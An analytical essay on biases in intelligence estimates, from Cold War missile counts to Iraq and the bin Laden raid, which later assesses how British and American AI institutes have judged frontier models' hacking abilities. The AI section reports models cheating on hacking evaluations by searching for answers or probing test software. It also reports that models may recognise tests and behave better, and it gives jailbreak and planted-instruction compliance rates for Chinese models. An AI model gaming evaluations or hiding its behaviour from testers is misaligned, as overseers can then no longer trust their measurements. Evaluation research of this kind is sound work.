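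Friedman acknowledges that his survey measures quick intuition. The participants were not preparing reports for ministers, and many were not intelligence analysts. Managers and colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts before they were scored. That review could explain why Friedman's study found too much confidence and the Canadian study too little, though the populations and the questions also differed. Friedman points out that group discussion can correct individual errors in some settings and make them worse in others.

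Overconfidence, like underconfidence, has different effects on likely and unlikely threats. Friedman's officials also erred at the low end, where statements they rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. When such a statement describes a threat, the officials are underestimating the threat. This error may matter more than the one at the high end. A government would probably prepare for an attack whether the true chance was 57 or 90 per cent, but the difference between 10 and 32 per cent could easily decide whether it called up reserves. The exact figures won't apply to real attacks, because Friedman's statements were true far more often than surprise attacks happen.

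### The tendency to say yes

Friedman also tested whether people favour whatever statement is put to them. For 280 questions, he asked some officials about one statement and others about its opposite. One group might estimate the chance that Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group, had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and the other the chance that Islamic State had killed more. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but the total averaged 110 per cent and exceeded 100 for 244 of the 280 questions.

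Friedman calls this a bias toward false positives and suggests it may contribute to threat inflation. One possible cause is that people find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false. In 2002, American analysts asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges, and decided it was. The tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman thinks the analysts might have done better if they had compared the two explanations from the start.

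But people who say yes too readily will also believe the statement "the enemy is deterred", so whether they lean toward alarm or reassurance depends on the question they are asked. Suppose the evidence supports a 30 per cent chance of attack, and people add five points to whatever statement they are considering, which is half of the ten-point excess in Friedman's pairs. They will say 35 per cent if their chief asks whether the enemy will attack, but 75 per cent if he asks whether the enemy will hold back, which implies a 25 per cent chance of attack.

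An institution's habitual questions therefore matter. A warning staff that works through a list of steps toward war keeps asking whether an attack is coming, so the bias should make it more alarmist. Before October 2023, Israeli military intelligence worked on the assumption that Hamas was deterred, and each quiet month seemed to confirm it. Miller's early estimates contain both kinds of error. In all 21 errors in the table for 1957 and 1958, the analysts affirmed a false statement. Most were false alarms about countries that didn't want the bomb, but at least three must have been false assurances.

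A five-point effect is small compared with the errors in the historical cases. In 1973 Israeli analysts called the probability of war "lower than low" the day before it began, and question wording alone can't explain that error. But Friedman's pairs do show that a tendency toward false positives, in the statistical sense, is not evidence that officials exaggerate threats. To show that officials exaggerate, someone would have to sort the statements into threats and reassurances and compare the two.

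Miller's count comes closest to such a comparison, although it covers only one subject and ends in 1966. The table lists what each study counted.

| Study | Question the officials were answering | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bollfrass, in Good Authority | How far has a country's nuclear programme got? | Toward reassurance since the 1960s, by ten to one |
| Montgomery and Mount (2014) | What are the known seekers of nuclear weapons doing, and how soon will they succeed? | Toward alarm, by nine cases to five |
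| Schneider | How many states will seek or acquire nuclear weapons? | Toward alarm in eight assessments of 12, slightly toward reassurance in three |
| Miller | Does a particular country intend to acquire them? | Toward alarm in 1957–58 (18 to 4), weakly toward reassurance in 1960–66 (13 to 8) |
| Mandel and Barnes; Mandel and Irwin | Will a given political or military event happen? | Almost none in the 1,514 forecasts, with too little confidence throughout; unknown for threats |
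| Stastny and Lehner | Will events on a range of subjects happen? | Mixed confidence, poor calibration; unknown for threats |
| Friedman | Is a given statement about world affairs true? | Toward "yes", which can mean alarm or reassurance |

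## Do agencies err in the direction of their last failure or their leaders' beliefs?

American estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons leaned strongly toward alarm in 1957 and 1958, but slightly toward reassurance in the 1960s. A fixed habit of exaggeration or complacency cannot explain a reversal within a few years. One possible explanation is overcorrection, in which an agency tries so hard not to repeat its last error that it makes the opposite one. Another is deference, in which an agency's judgements drift toward what its political leaders believe. An agency's next error should be predictable from its last scandal if it overcorrects, or from who is in office if it defers.

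### Changing the threshold without improving

The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong", in which one set of critics attacks an agency for a miss and another for a false alarm. After 11 September 2001, critics said the American agencies had failed to connect the dots, and after the invasion of Iraq they said the agencies had connected too many. Tetlock and Mellers think that agencies respond to a miss by requiring less evidence before they warn, which leads to false alarms, and then respond to those by requiring more, which leads to the next miss.

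The idea comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling real signals from noise. Suppose an agency scores each case by how threatening the evidence looks. Harmless cases average 0 and real threats average 1.5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The table shows what happens when the agency judges 100 real threats and 100 harmless cases.

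| Agency | Warns above a score of | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently blamed for a miss | 0.25 | 11 | 40 |
| Recently blamed for a false alarm | 1.25 | 40 | 11 |
| With better evidence, so that real threats average 2.5 | 1.25 | 11 | 11 |

Blame reverses the direction of the agency's errors but leaves the total at 51. Better evidence or analysis reduces the total, and Tetlock and Mellers want governments to judge agencies on that. They admit that nobody knows how well the agencies can tell real threats from harmless cases, and they propose the cycle as a hypothesis but don't test it. They also suggest that constant blame may lead an agency to obscure its record so that critics have less to attack. Such an agency would become vaguer and might not shift toward either kind of error.

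In estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons, false alarms became much rarer in the 1960s, while the share of real cases missed hardly rose. Agencies therefore do not seem to have simply raised their threshold for concluding that a country wanted them.

### Errors since the 1950s

People who believe in overcorrection usually point to a sequence of well-known American errors.

| Period | Judgement | Outcome | Direction of error |
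|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of heavy bombers and long-range missiles | It built far fewer | Alarm |
| 1960s | Soviet missile building would slow down | It continued rapidly | Reassurance |
| 1976 to mid-1980s | Soviet forces were larger or growing faster than the agencies had thought | The new figures were often too high | Alarm |
| After 2001 | More attacks on the scale of 11 September were likely | None followed in the United States | Alarm |
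| 2011 | Osama bin Laden might well not be in the compound at Abbottabad, Pakistan | He was there | Doubt |
| 2021 | The Afghan government would survive for months | It fell within days | Reassurance |
| 2022 | Russia would invade Ukraine and quickly defeat it | It invaded but failed to take Kyiv | None on the invasion, alarm on Russian strength |

The Cold War cases seem at first to fit the idea that agencies overcorrect for their last failure. The overestimates of the 1950s followed two misses, the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the North Korean attack of 1950. Satellite photographs discredited the "missile gap" in 1961, and the next estimates were too low. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the official forecasts of the 1960s with what the Soviet Union had built and showed that they had usually been too low. Two years later the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel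 of outside experts called Team B study the same evidence as the agency's own analysts. Team B accused the agency of underestimating Soviet ambitions, but it overestimated several Soviet weapons. The agencies' own figures for Soviet missile warheads were also too high from 1978 to 1985.

The timing makes it less convincing that public criticism caused the swing. In *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, the economist Latham compared the American estimates with counts made after the Cold War. He found that the estimates of land-based missile launchers caught up with the real number early in Richard Nixon's presidency, which began in 1969, and then became far too high. The swing therefore seems to have begun before Wohlstetter's criticism could have had much effect, and certainly before Team B. The analysts may have noticed their own mistake, in which case public blame did not cause the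 change. Team B's members were also outsiders, so their overestimates don't show how the agency reacted to criticism.

The fears after 11 September fit the last-failure explanation better. After missing one attack, many officials expected more, and in 2002 the agencies raised their false alarm about Iraq. But analysts with no fear of blame should also have become more worried, because the attack showed what al-Qaeda could do. Only worry beyond what the evidence justified counts as overcorrection, and nobody has measured how much there was. The new security measures may also have prevented some attacks.

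### The odds on bin Laden

The best evidence that a past failure affects later judgements comes from the search for bin Laden. In spring 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was living in the Abbottabad compound. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the leader of the CIA's search team said 95 per cent, most people said about 80, and a few said 40 or 30.

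Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put the probability that bin Laden was in the compound at 60 per cent. He had worked on the Iraqi weapons question, which had made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial information. Reason's *Osama Bin Laden Raid Launched Amidst Debate, Thin Evidence* quotes him as saying that the case for Iraqi weapons had been "much stronger" than the case for bin Laden's presence. In a book extract published in New Humanist, the political scientist Amy Zegart writes that analysts who had lived through the Iraq failure gave lower probabilities than those with recent successes against terrorists. The Sun Journal describes the widespread scepticism as part of a major change in the American agencies, which now encouraged debate to avoid another "slam-dunk", the word the CIA's director had used about the case against Iraq.

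People had another failure in mind besides Iraq. Kompas (2011) recounts that less than two years earlier, the CIA had trusted an informant who promised to lead it to bin Laden's deputy. He blew himself up at a base in Khost, Afghanistan, and killed seven CIA employees. The lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" whose job was to question the evidence, so it may not have reflected what the team's members believed.

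Ordinary caution could also have lowered the odds officials gave. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain that cautious people understate the chance of something they hope for and overstate the chance of something they fear. An official who wanted to avoid a failed raid would therefore doubt that bin Laden was there, but might exaggerate the chance of a terrorist attack. The doubts of 2011 are poor evidence that Iraq had made the agencies complacent about threats.

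Morell put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60 per cent, so finding him there did not prove Morell wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser calculate that estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent average 69 per cent. Without the Red Team's 40, the average is 78. Obama settled on about fifty-fifty, which made him more doubtful than most of his advisers.

Morell said that the advisers had all seen the same intelligence, and that their differing estimates depended more on past experience. This supports the idea that people overcorrect, but the advisers had different experiences to correct for. If some members of an agency are reacting to a false alarm while others are encouraged by a success, the agency as a whole may not shift in either direction.

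### Kabul and Kyiv

In June 2021 news organisations reported an American intelligence assessment that the Afghan government could fall about six months after US troops left. By around 10 August the reported estimate had shortened to 90 days. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August.

Whether this was overcorrection depends on which earlier failure the agencies were reacting to. If it was the false alarm about Iraqi weapons, they may have become too slow to expect the worst. But in 2014 they had overrated the Iraqi army, which collapsed at Mosul when Islamic State attacked. An agency overcorrecting for Mosul would have been too quick to predict the Afghan army's collapse.

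Ukraine presents the same difficulty. In January 2022 President Joe Biden released secret intelligence to warn that Russia was about to invade. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that the Americans were exaggerating, but they stood by their judgement. An agency still afraid of repeating the Iraq error would probably have been more hesitant. But American officials also thought Kyiv could fall within days, and that error looks like an overcorrection for Kabul, where they had overestimated a friendly army.

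A simpler explanation for the errors about the Afghan and Ukrainian armies is that analysts can count soldiers and weapons much more easily than they can judge whether the soldiers will fight. The Afghan army was much larger than the Taliban on paper, and Russia's army was much stronger than Ukraine's. Anyone who relied on those comparisons would have been too reassuring about Kabul and too alarmed about Kyiv, even if the mistake about Kabul had no influence on the judgment about Kyiv.

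### How a short sequence can be made to fit

If the direction of each error were as random as a coin toss, about half of all errors would still be in the opposite direction to the one before. To find overcorrection, we would need to see the direction change more often than that. If we count the doubts about bin Laden as reassurance and the error about Russian strength as alarm, the direction changes four times out of a possible six across the table's seven errors. Coin tosses would produce at least four changes about a third of the time.

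The strength of the evidence for overcorrection depends on which misses are counted. The table leaves out 11 September. Adding it gives six changes out of seven, which would look like fairly strong evidence, since coin tosses would match or beat that only one time in 16. But there is an equally good case for adding the misses before the 1973 war, about Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and at Mosul in 2014. Adding those three as well gives six changes out of ten, which coin tosses would match or beat 38 per cent of the time.

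Each of these lists is defensible, so a writer can find a strong pattern or none by choosing the cases. A fair test would select failures by a rule set before anyone looked at their direction. The rule could be to include every error that led to an official inquiry, although that would over-represent misses.

### Why an ambitious director might shade a report

Latham's explanation for changes in lean is deference. His model involves a president and an intelligence director during the Cold War, and it works as follows:

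1. The president already has a belief about whether the Soviet threat is high or low. A hawk thinks it is probably high, and a dove thinks it is probably low.
2. The director sees secret evidence and reports that the threat is high or low. Excellent directors are always right, while ordinary ones have evidence that is right only most of the time. The president does not know which kind of director is in the post.
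3. The truth may or may not come out.
4. The president decides whether to keep the director. Presidents want to leave their successors an excellent one, and all directors want to stay.

Suppose a hawk thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the threat is high, and an ordinary director's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. The hawk expects an excellent director, who is always right, to report a high threat 80 per cent of the time, and an honest ordinary director to do so only 62 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If half of all directors are excellent, a report of a high threat therefore raises the hawk's estimate of the chance that the director is excellent from 50 to 56 per cent, while a report of a low threat reduces it to 34 per cent.

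An ordinary director with evidence of a low threat now has a reason to report a high one. The president is only making a sensible inference from a strong belief, and has not asked for flattery. A dovish president makes the opposite inference, which gives an ordinary director a reason to play down alarming evidence.

The president knows that directors have this incentive, which limits how often they can act on it. If ordinary directors always reported a high threat to a hawk, such reports would no longer be a sign that a director was excellent. In the example, if the truth never came out, ordinary directors would misreport about 47 per cent of the evidence that contradicted the hawk's belief.

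The other limit on misreporting is the risk of exposure. A report that turns out to be wrong shows that the director is not excellent. In the example, if the chance of reappointment rises in proportion to the president's confidence, misreporting stops helping the director once the chance that the truth will come out in time exceeds about 48 per cent. We should therefore expect the most misreporting where nobody can check the reports soon, as with forecasts several years ahead.

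In Latham's example from the Vietnam War, American strategy depended on killing enemy fighters faster than they could be replaced, but official estimates of the number of guerrillas were persistently too low. When the CIA analyst Sam Adams found captured documents suggesting that the figure for one province was wrong by a factor of ten, senior officials put his memo on "indefinite hold". President Lyndon Johnson tended to treat unwelcome reports as disloyal. In 1968 another analyst, George Carver, gave Johnson the higher figures and assumed he had ruined his career, but Johnson thanked him. Fear of displeasing a president can thus suppress information that the president would have accepted.

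### Testing deference on Soviet weapons

To test the model, Latham collected 317 estimates of Soviet heavy bombers, land-based intercontinental missiles and submarine-launched missiles from top secret American reports. Some were of current numbers and others were forecasts. He subtracted the numbers that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published after the Cold War from each estimate, so a positive error means an overestimate. The largest average overestimates came under Dwight Eisenhower, when the reports described a fast-growing missile force that did not exist. Under Johnson the estimates of land-based missiles were much too low.

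He measured how hawkish the seven presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan were in two ways. One was a standard left-right score based on the positions they took on votes in Congress. The other compared their speeches on defence with the language of the most liberal and most conservative 10% of Congress. He used only speeches from before each president received secret briefings, so the intelligence reports could not have influenced the speech score.

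On both measures, more hawkish presidents received higher estimates. A president who was more hawkish by one standard deviation, a typical difference between presidents, received estimates that were higher by about 60 weapons of each type. That is a large error for bombers, since the Soviet Union never had more than about 150, but a small one compared with the more than 1,000 land-based missiles it had by the 1970s.

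The table shows how many weapons each extra point of hawkishness added to the error, on a scale from about −1 to 1.

| Version of the test | Left-right score | Speech score |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 123 | 128 |
| Only reports from before Jimmy Carter's presidency | 151 | 156 |
| Allowing for differences between CIA directors | 129 | 119 |
| Allowing for tension between the superpowers | 83 | 89 |
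| One average per president | 61 | 71 |

The effect might have arisen because presidents appointed directors who shared their views, but it was at least as strong before Carter, when new presidents did not usually replace the CIA's director. Hawks might also have won elections in tense times, when analysts were more worried anyway. Latham measured tension by the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin*'s judgment of how close the world is to catastrophe. Accounting for tension reduced the effect by about a third. In the analysis using the speech score, tension also had a separate effect.

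The effect was stronger for forecasts than for current numbers, as the model implies. Each extra point of hawkishness on the left-right score added about 42 weapons to estimates for the current year and about 164 to forecasts. Hawkishness had no reliable effect in a president's first year, perhaps because analysts needed time to learn what the new president believed.

The greatest weakness of Latham's study is that all 317 estimates went to only seven presidents. When he reduced the data to one average per president, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. He acknowledges that he could not apply the usual corrections for such a small group.

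Eisenhower's presidency is also hard to reconcile with the theory. The agencies made their largest errors under him, but the speech score ranks him as the third most dovish of the seven. In January 1961 he told Congress that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap looked like another, so the agencies had sent their most exaggerated reports to a president who distrusted them. When Latham measured errors as percentages, the speech score had a reliable effect only if he left Eisenhower out, and the left-right score then no longer had one.

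The estimates under Carter are also hard to explain by leaders' beliefs. He is one of the two most dovish presidents on both measures, but estimates of Soviet missiles and warheads were too high during his presidency as well as Reagan's.

### When leaders press agencies and when they ignore them

In Latham's model, the director slants the report without being asked. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, asks why leaders would ever pressure an agency when they could ignore reports they disliked. Forcing an agency to change its conclusions risks a scandal, and leaders can get advice elsewhere.

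Rovner argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they need help persuading other people. A leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy wants the agencies to support it, because the public assumes the agencies know secrets nobody else does. Leaders may offer rewards, threaten punishments, or only hint at the conclusion they want, all of which Rovner calls politicization. Leaders who don't need this help are more likely to neglect intelligence that contradicts their beliefs.

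Rovner tested this by comparing pairs of cases. Johnson's government first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it. The Nixon and Ford administrations had different policies, but both politicized intelligence on Soviet weapons, and Rovner treats Team B as an example of this. He also compared how the American and British governments used intelligence before the Iraq War. Domestic politics explained the pressure on agencies better than their organization or the personalities involved.

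In Rovner's account, the direction of error depends on which policy a leader wants support for. A leader who wants a new war needs the enemy to look dangerous, while one continuing an unpopular war needs it to look weak. Johnson ranks as a dove on Latham's speech score, but a general measure of hawkishness would miss his need for evidence of progress, which was what mattered in Vietnam.

The two theories also differ on which reports will be distorted. In Rovner's theory, leaders want public support, so the pressure should mainly affect what agencies say in public. Latham studied reports that only the president, the military chiefs and the National Security Council could see, so those reports could not have helped win over voters.

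Both theories are difficult to apply to Iraq. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed after the invasion, found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and concluded that the analysts told Bush what they believed and were "simply wrong". Latham points to the commission's finding that reports meant only for the president were more alarmist and less nuanced than others, and thinks some pandering was involved. Both may be right, because officials can come to share a leader's belief sincerely. Rovner calls this excessive harmony, in which neither side challenges the other. Whatever the cause, the 2002 estimate contained little to help readers question its conclusions. According to *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, the estimate had 42 paragraphs supporting its main conclusions about Iraqi weapons and a two-paragraph box containing the chief objection.

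### What would separate overcorrection from deference?

The Iraq case cannot be used to test which explanation is right, because both predict a false alarm. The agencies had just missed an attack, and their president was inclined to believe that Iraq was dangerous. A better test would use cases in which the last failure and the leader's beliefs should have pushed the agencies in opposite directions.

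| Estimate | Last notable error | Leader's inclination | Direction of the new estimate | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles, late 1950s | Misses in 1949 and 1950 | Eisenhower doubted the gap | Alarm | Overcorrection |
| Soviet missiles, mid-1960s | False alarm about the missile gap | Johnson was relatively dovish | Reassurance | Either |
| Guerrillas in Vietnam | None that stands out | Johnson wanted evidence of progress | Reassurance | Deference |
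| Soviet warheads, 1978–80 | Underestimates in the 1960s | Carter was relatively dovish | Alarm | Overcorrection |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Miss in 2001 | Bush expected to find them | Alarm | Either |
| Iranian nuclear weapons, 2007 | False alarm about Iraq | Bush was worried about Iran | Reassurance | Overcorrection |

The Iranian case is the clearest, because Bush was president both before and after the Iraq failure. In 2007 the agencies judged that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons work in 2003. This weakened the case for Bush's hard line, so it counts against the idea that agencies defer to their leaders' beliefs. *Cloak and stagger*, a 2008 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argues that the agencies had become too cautious after Iraq and were underestimating both Iran and Syria. But in 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations nuclear watchdog, also concluded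 that Iran's coordinated weapons work had ended in 2003, although some activities continued until 2009. The agencies may therefore have learned from their mistake in Iraq rather than overcorrected for it.

Overcorrection fits the cases in this table better than deference does, but as with the longer sequence, someone had to choose the cases and decide which earlier error the analysts were reacting to. Timing would be better evidence. If agencies overcorrect, their lean should change after a scandal even when the same leader stays in office. If they defer, it should change a year or so after a new leader arrives, with or without a scandal. Latham's data could support part of this test. He controlled for earlier Soviet weapon numbers, but not for the agencies' own earlier errors.

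Researchers could also compare people who saw the same evidence. Allied agencies often share intelligence but serve leaders with different beliefs, so if agencies defer to their leaders, their conclusions should differ. Advisers with different histories can also serve the same leader. When Obama's advisers estimated the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, Morell said 60 per cent and the leader of the search team said 95. Deference to Obama cannot explain that difference.

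Zegart writes in her New Humanist extract that about 20,000 American analysts produce thousands of estimates a year. Scoring those estimates would show much more clearly when the lean changed. This would not fully solve Latham's problem, because even thousands of American estimates would cover only a few presidents and a few major scandals. Researchers would need to score estimates from several countries to find many changes of leader that did not coincide with a recent failure.

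## How have government AI institutes erred so far?

The British and American AI institutes publish more of their findings than intelligence agencies do, and outsiders can test many of the same models. Outsiders can therefore check some of the institutes' judgements within months, without waiting decades for declassified files. But most of what the institutes publish describes what a model can do now and contains no forecast that could later prove wrong.

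### Whom the institutes answer to and what they can see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to ministers. It has tested advanced models since November 2023 and summarised two years of results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report was meant to "cut through hype and misinformation".

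AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. When the name changed, ministers told it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation. It became the industry's main government contact and took on assessing foreign models. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* connects this work to the US AI Action Plan, which also aims to secure American leadership.

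Both institutes were still testing models in the second half of 2026, sometimes together. AISI had also moved closer to the prime minister. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. In November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

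The institutes depend on developers for access to the most advanced closed models. OpenAI let AISI test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, and developers sometimes switch off the filters that block dangerous requests so AISI can measure a model's full ability. But AISI did not have full access to the written reasoning of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI can test those without the developers' help.

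### Progress faster than the trend

AISI measures hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. It estimated, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* recounts. Two models it tested that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend implied.

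The difference between the two estimates is large:

**growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)**

The length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A department that planned its defences around the November figure would have prepared for about half the growth.

AISI describes the trend as a curve fitted to past results, not a prediction, so calling these figures failed forecasts is slightly harsh. The February estimate also depends on its starting date, since it counts only from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. But the faster rate did not depend on one unusual model, as the February figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Results from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

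The tests also had too few hard tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell how far beyond them the model's ability went.

### Was the Mythos assessment inflated?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from its predecessors. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

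AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site.

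Much of the public argument was about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Quinn wrote for the news site DIGIT that the question was still open, since AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI had said so in its own assessment. Its test range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real network. AISI responded by promising harder ranges.

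In June, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishing between finding a flaw in software and exploiting one. On a combined index, mostly of exploitation tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index includes AISI's results, so it is only partly an independent check on them, but newer tests from other researchers also showed large gains.

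The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 organisations recorded many more serious vulnerabilities than in 2025, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

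Epoch AI's review therefore supports AISI's main conclusion. If anything, AISI's first results understated the model's abilities, because they came from an early version. A newer version that AISI received later finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's judgement that the two companies' models had reached a similar level. Epoch AI found that this was true of the early Mythos Preview, but that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at exploiting flaws.

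Results from AISI's range could hardly have settled which model was better. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the newer Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten. If the two models had been equally good, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large in Mythos Preview's favour nearly one time in five.

### How a test can reassure or alarm wrongly

A test will make a model look safer than it is if the testers make only a weak attempt to draw out its ability. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI limits each task in its task-length measure to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It also uses simple software to connect the model to its tools. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, which a criminal or a foreign government could exceed.

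Testing a model only a few times can also give false reassurance. A model that does something dangerous in one run out of 35 has about a three in four chance of getting through ten runs without doing it. Even a measured success rate can seem less worrying than it should, because an attacker can try more than once. If a model completes an attack in three attempts out of ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

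A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. It can also mistake a real target for part of an exercise and do something it would otherwise refuse to do. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes more generally that oversight could weaken as models become more capable.

Other features of a test exaggerate the danger. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a small, weakly defended network, and AISI has built in a route to the goal. Real intruders usually have to break in first, and there may be no route to their goal. Switching off the developer's filters gives a fair picture of the model's ability but overstates what a member of the public could do with it.

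Models can inflate their evaluation scores by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to break the rules of its hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or probing the software that ran the test. AISI staff read the records of each published evaluation by hand, and as far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has raised its published results. But cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected METR's evaluation of it.

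By December 2026 AISI could answer the complaint that its ranges were too easy. It had spent five months building a new one, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges and no planted attack route. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

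*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." In April, it was reasonable to doubt whether success on a weak network meant much for stronger ones. Eight months later, a model had succeeded on both, sooner than either the doubters or AISI had expected.

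### The Chinese models

CAISI's best-known assessments concern Chinese models. In autumn 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* lists some of the figures:

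- One DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in its material.
- DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. The American models complied with 8 per cent.
- One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 per cent less on average.

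These findings are reassuring about how close China is to the leading American companies, and alarming about what might happen to a business that uses DeepSeek. Both conclusions suited a department that wanted customers to buy American, but that does not make either of them wrong. Lutnick went further than the test results when he called reliance on such models "dangerous and shortsighted" (quoted in Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

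The reassuring part has some outside support. According to figures summarised on AISI's website, leading open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones in hacking ability through most of 2025. The security gap is real but matters less for deliberate misuse because, as NIST acknowledges in a later assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Adoption was the least reassuring of the four lags, because downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

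In November 2025, CAISI judged that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. This was right by an outside measure, since the testing company Artificial Analysis placed the model second in the world, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025).

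The two institutes tested its successor, Kimi K3, together in 2026. It reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The later steps are harder, so the step counts understate how far Kimi K3 was behind the American models. NIST reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it access.

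AISI has also estimated that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI separately estimated the lag at six to seven months, within AISI's range.

### Did anyone warn of the break-ins?

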